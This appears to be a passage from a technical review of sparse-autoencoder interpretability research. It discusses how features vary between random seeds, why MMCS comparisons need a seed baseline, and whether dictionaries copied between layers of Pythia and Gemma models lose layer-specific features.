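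The interpretability test used 64 latents sampled from each dictionary, or 0.5% of the latents for Pythia-160M and 0.2% for Pythia-1B. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a description of each latent from 10 passages that activated it and 10 random ones, and used the description for the detection and fuzzing tests. Scores improved as the groups became tighter, until AMAD reached about 0.2, and then levelled off. At the chosen number of groups, the scores were close to those for single-layer dictionaries.

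Detection scores are weak evidence that the latents are right. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, and the dictionaries could still get high detection scores. Most of their latents failed to reappear when the researchers retrained the dictionaries with a different random seed, so a latent can have a plausible description without being reproducible.

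### Whether one label fits every layer

Each latent in a group dictionary gets a single description, but the layers can use its direction differently. Suppose a latent fires on every sense of the word "strike" at layer 5. If layer 7 adds information about labour disputes along the same direction, the latent will also fire on "picket" and "walkout" at layer 8. A description based on examples from layer 5 would be wrong at layer 8, and one based on examples from all layers might be too vague to use.

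An average score across layers can hide a failure at one of them. Suppose a description predicts a latent's activity with 95% accuracy at three layers in a group of four, but only 50%, or chance, at the fourth. The average is still 84%. Ghilardi and colleagues report only averages, but they state that they computed all their metrics for each layer before averaging, so the values for separate layers may already exist.

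A direct test would be to write each latent's description from examples at one layer and score it on each of the other layers. For 64 latents and four layers, this would require 64 descriptions and 192 scores per group dictionary. Until someone runs this test, a careful user would check a label at the layer under study before relying on it. The same applies to labels inherited through copying, where fine-tuning may also have changed the latent.

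### How much fresh dictionaries differ from each other

Two dictionaries can learn different features even when the model, layer and training data are the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the random seed used to initialize their weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and decoder column both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other dictionary. Dictionaries with 32,768 latents, trained on the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M for 8 billion tokens, shared only 42% of their latents. Dictionaries with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

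The share of latents without a match fell only slowly as more seeds were added. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Unshared latents were less interpretable on average, but some had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in another dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A single training run from scratch therefore misses features that another run would find.

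The earlier *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to the choice between two seeds. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds. They attribute the difference to the earlier paper's smaller dictionaries and its use of ReLU with an L1 penalty, which gives more consistent latents than TopK. In their tests, overlap fell when they added latents or allowed more of them to be active, and it rose with longer training.

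In a larger experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effect of the encoder function. For their main TopK setting, they trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a match for it, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table compares encoder functions at similar sparsity.

| Encoder | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
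|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

More training reduced the share of unstable features for TopK, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. These dictionaries match each other much more closely than those of Paulo and Belrose, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder columns and studied a smaller dictionary at a different site.

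Many of the disagreements between dictionaries occur without any loss of information. The unstable latents from different runs lay in much the same low-dimensional region of the activation space, although their individual directions rarely matched. In a synthetic test with 100 known features, 20 of them confined to a plane, dictionaries recovered the plane but learned different directions within it. A latent without a match may therefore only show that two dictionaries divide the same region differently. Showing that a feature is lost also requires checking that no small group of latents represents it jointly.

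### Why MMCS needs a seed baseline

The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) between a reused dictionary and one trained from scratch on the same layer can be interpreted only alongside the MMCS between two from-scratch dictionaries with the same settings and different seeds. Suppose the reused dictionary scores 0.70 against a from-scratch one. If two from-scratch dictionaries score 0.72 against each other, the reused dictionary is about as similar to them as they are to each other. If they score 0.95, the reused dictionary has learned substantially different features.

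The baseline has to come from the same model, layer, width and encoder function, because it varies so much between setups. Gadgil and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.204 between runs of their wide dictionaries on Pythia-160M. The layer-transfer copies had only 6,144 latents and used JumpReLU with a penalty on total latent size. The seed studies suggest that two dictionaries of this kind trained from scratch would agree fairly well, so a low MMCS would be more worrying for the copies than for the TopK group dictionaries. Ghilardi and colleagues report no seed baseline in either paper.

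The decline with depth is also hard to interpret without a baseline for variation between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. If the residual stream of Pythia-160M behaves similarly, seed variation doesn't explain the steady decline through the middle layers, and the copies really do diverge more with depth there. The sharp drop at the second-to-last layer probably has a different cause. That copy starts from the last layer's dictionary, whose directions suit activations unlike those of any other layer, and fine-tuning may have left many of those directions largely unchanged.

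### What matching latent numbers can hide

Because a copied latent keeps its source's number, a researcher can use that number to follow latent 949 through three layers. Without the numbers, the researcher would have to compare about 38 million pairs to find the best partner for every latent in two dictionaries of 6,144 latents each, and some latents would have no good partner. Ghilardi and colleagues chose their copying measure for this reason.

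Similarity between copied latents can overstate how well features persist in the model itself. The paired latents share an index because one began as an exact copy of the other, and fine-tuning used a third of the original learning rate. A latent that rarely activates gets few training examples, and a dead one gets none, so part of the similarity may be left over from initialization.

Copying a dictionary to a distant layer would show how much the copying score depends on the starting weights. Suppose a dictionary from layer 8 is fine-tuned on layer 1, where most of layer 8's features can't exist yet. If its latents still activate on most of the same tokens as the source latents, the score mainly measures how little fine-tuning changed the weights. A researcher could also match the source dictionary with one trained independently on the new layer. A feature that persists in the model should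 appear in both, but at a different index.

Independently trained dictionaries can also share a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every *Gemma Scope* dictionary began from the same random seed. They suspect the shared seed helped other researchers find similar latents at different layers of Gemma 2.

### Whether features persist from layer to layer

In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired the latents of *Gemma Scope* dictionaries at different layers by finding the one-to-one matching that minimizes the difference between their weights. They first folded each latent's JumpReLU threshold into its weights so that differences in scale between layers wouldn't affect the matching. A language model then compared the existing descriptions of the paired latents and rated them as the same, possibly the same or different.

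Features matched from layers 10, 12 and 20 became less similar in meaning with distance but remained noticeably related for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues blame this mainly on the dictionaries, whose L0 drops from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, then rises to 125 at layer 4. Choosing early dictionaries with more similar L0 improved the results, so the lack of same-meaning pairs doesn't show that early features vanish after one layer.

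The shared seed probably doesn't explain the whole result. If the shared starting weights had kept matching latents at the same index in each layer, pairing latents by index would have given a small error. Instead, the error was large, and the matching procedure had to reorder the latents. The shared seed may still have made the dictionaries more alike than independent ones would be, and repeating the analysis with different seeds would show by how much.

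In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) asked where each latent comes from. For a latent in the residual stream after a layer of Gemma 2 2B, they found the closest match in the stream before that layer, in the attention block's output and in the feedforward block's output, then checked which of these matches were active at the same time as the latent. A match only in the earlier stream suggests that the feature passed through the layer, while a match only in a block's output suggests that the feature is new.

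In the first six layers, many latents had no active match anywhere. From about layer 16, a growing share came from the preceding stream, and after layer 18 the feedforward blocks contributed fewer new ones. Laptev and colleagues then tested whether removing the matched predecessor from the activation switched off the later latent. Choosing the closest match worked much better than picking at random from the five closest, which suggests a causal link and not just similar weights. The main experiments again used *Gemma Scope* dictionaries, so the caveat about the shared seed applies here too.

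Gerasimov and colleagues also found that latents with a match in the next layer of GPT-2 were mostly the stable ones. They trained their own dictionaries, so this finding doesn't depend on *Gemma Scope*. It suggests that the features most likely to carry over between layers are also those that would appear in any training run.

### The case that copying is harmful

The worry about layer-specific features is an argument with four premises:

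1. A fine-tuned copy keeps many of its source's meanings.
2. Some of those meanings are of little use at the new layer.
3. The new layer represents features that the source layer lacks.
4. Fine-tuning doesn't redirect enough latents to capture the new features.

If all four hold, a copied dictionary should miss more of the new layer's features than a fresh one would.

There is fairly good evidence that a dictionary's latents keep their old meanings when it is reused at another layer, even allowing for dead latents and the effect of initialization. Whether those meanings are still useful depends on the layer's depth and the direction of copying. In the second half of Gemma 2 2B, most features carry over to the next layer, so most old latents remain useful in a dictionary copied forward. Old latents are more likely to be useless in early layers and in dictionaries copied backward, which inherit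 latents for features the model hasn't computed yet. Pythia-160M may also behave differently from Gemma because its neighbouring layers differ so much.

Each layer writes to the residual stream, so new features do appear. The feature flow results suggest that fewer appear in the last third of Gemma 2 2B than in the middle. If this holds for other models, copying between late layers should be safest, apart from the last layer. The falling MMCS on Pythia-160M would suggest roughly the opposite, which is another reason to want a seed baseline for that model.

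No one has directly tested the claim that fine-tuning fails to redirect latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues offer some indirect evidence against it. They built new dictionaries from latents that had recurred across several training runs, then tuned them for about 2 million tokens. Explained variance recovered almost to the normal level, and some latents moved away from their stable starting directions toward ones that fewer runs would find. Copied latents can therefore change quickly when this lowers the error. However, these dictionaries stayed on one layer, and fine-tuning is unlikely to move a latent that still helps reduce the error.

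With TopK and a large width, even a fresh dictionary lacks many latents that another seed would produce. The harm from copying is therefore only the loss beyond what a fresh dictionary would already miss.

Neither a seed baseline for one layer nor any other single-layer score can show that copying makes the gaps in neighbouring dictionaries coincide. Someone who searches every layer for a feature is then more likely to miss it. For example, if a feature persists across two layers and half of all training runs capture it, two independent dictionaries both miss it 25% of the time. If the second is a copy that inherits every gap, both miss it 50% of the time. In the main TopK experiment, about 38% of latents fell between the stable and unstable extremes, so this could affect many features.

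Training two more dictionaries from scratch for each layer, with different seeds, would test the main claim on Pythia-160M. Each layer would then have three from-scratch dictionaries, including the existing one. A researcher could take the latents that two of them share, then count how many appear in the third and how many in the copy. If the third contains 90% of them and the copy 89%, copying loses almost nothing that training from scratch would reliably find. If the copy contains only 70%, the researcher could inspect the missing latents, especially those with no match in the source layer's dictionary.
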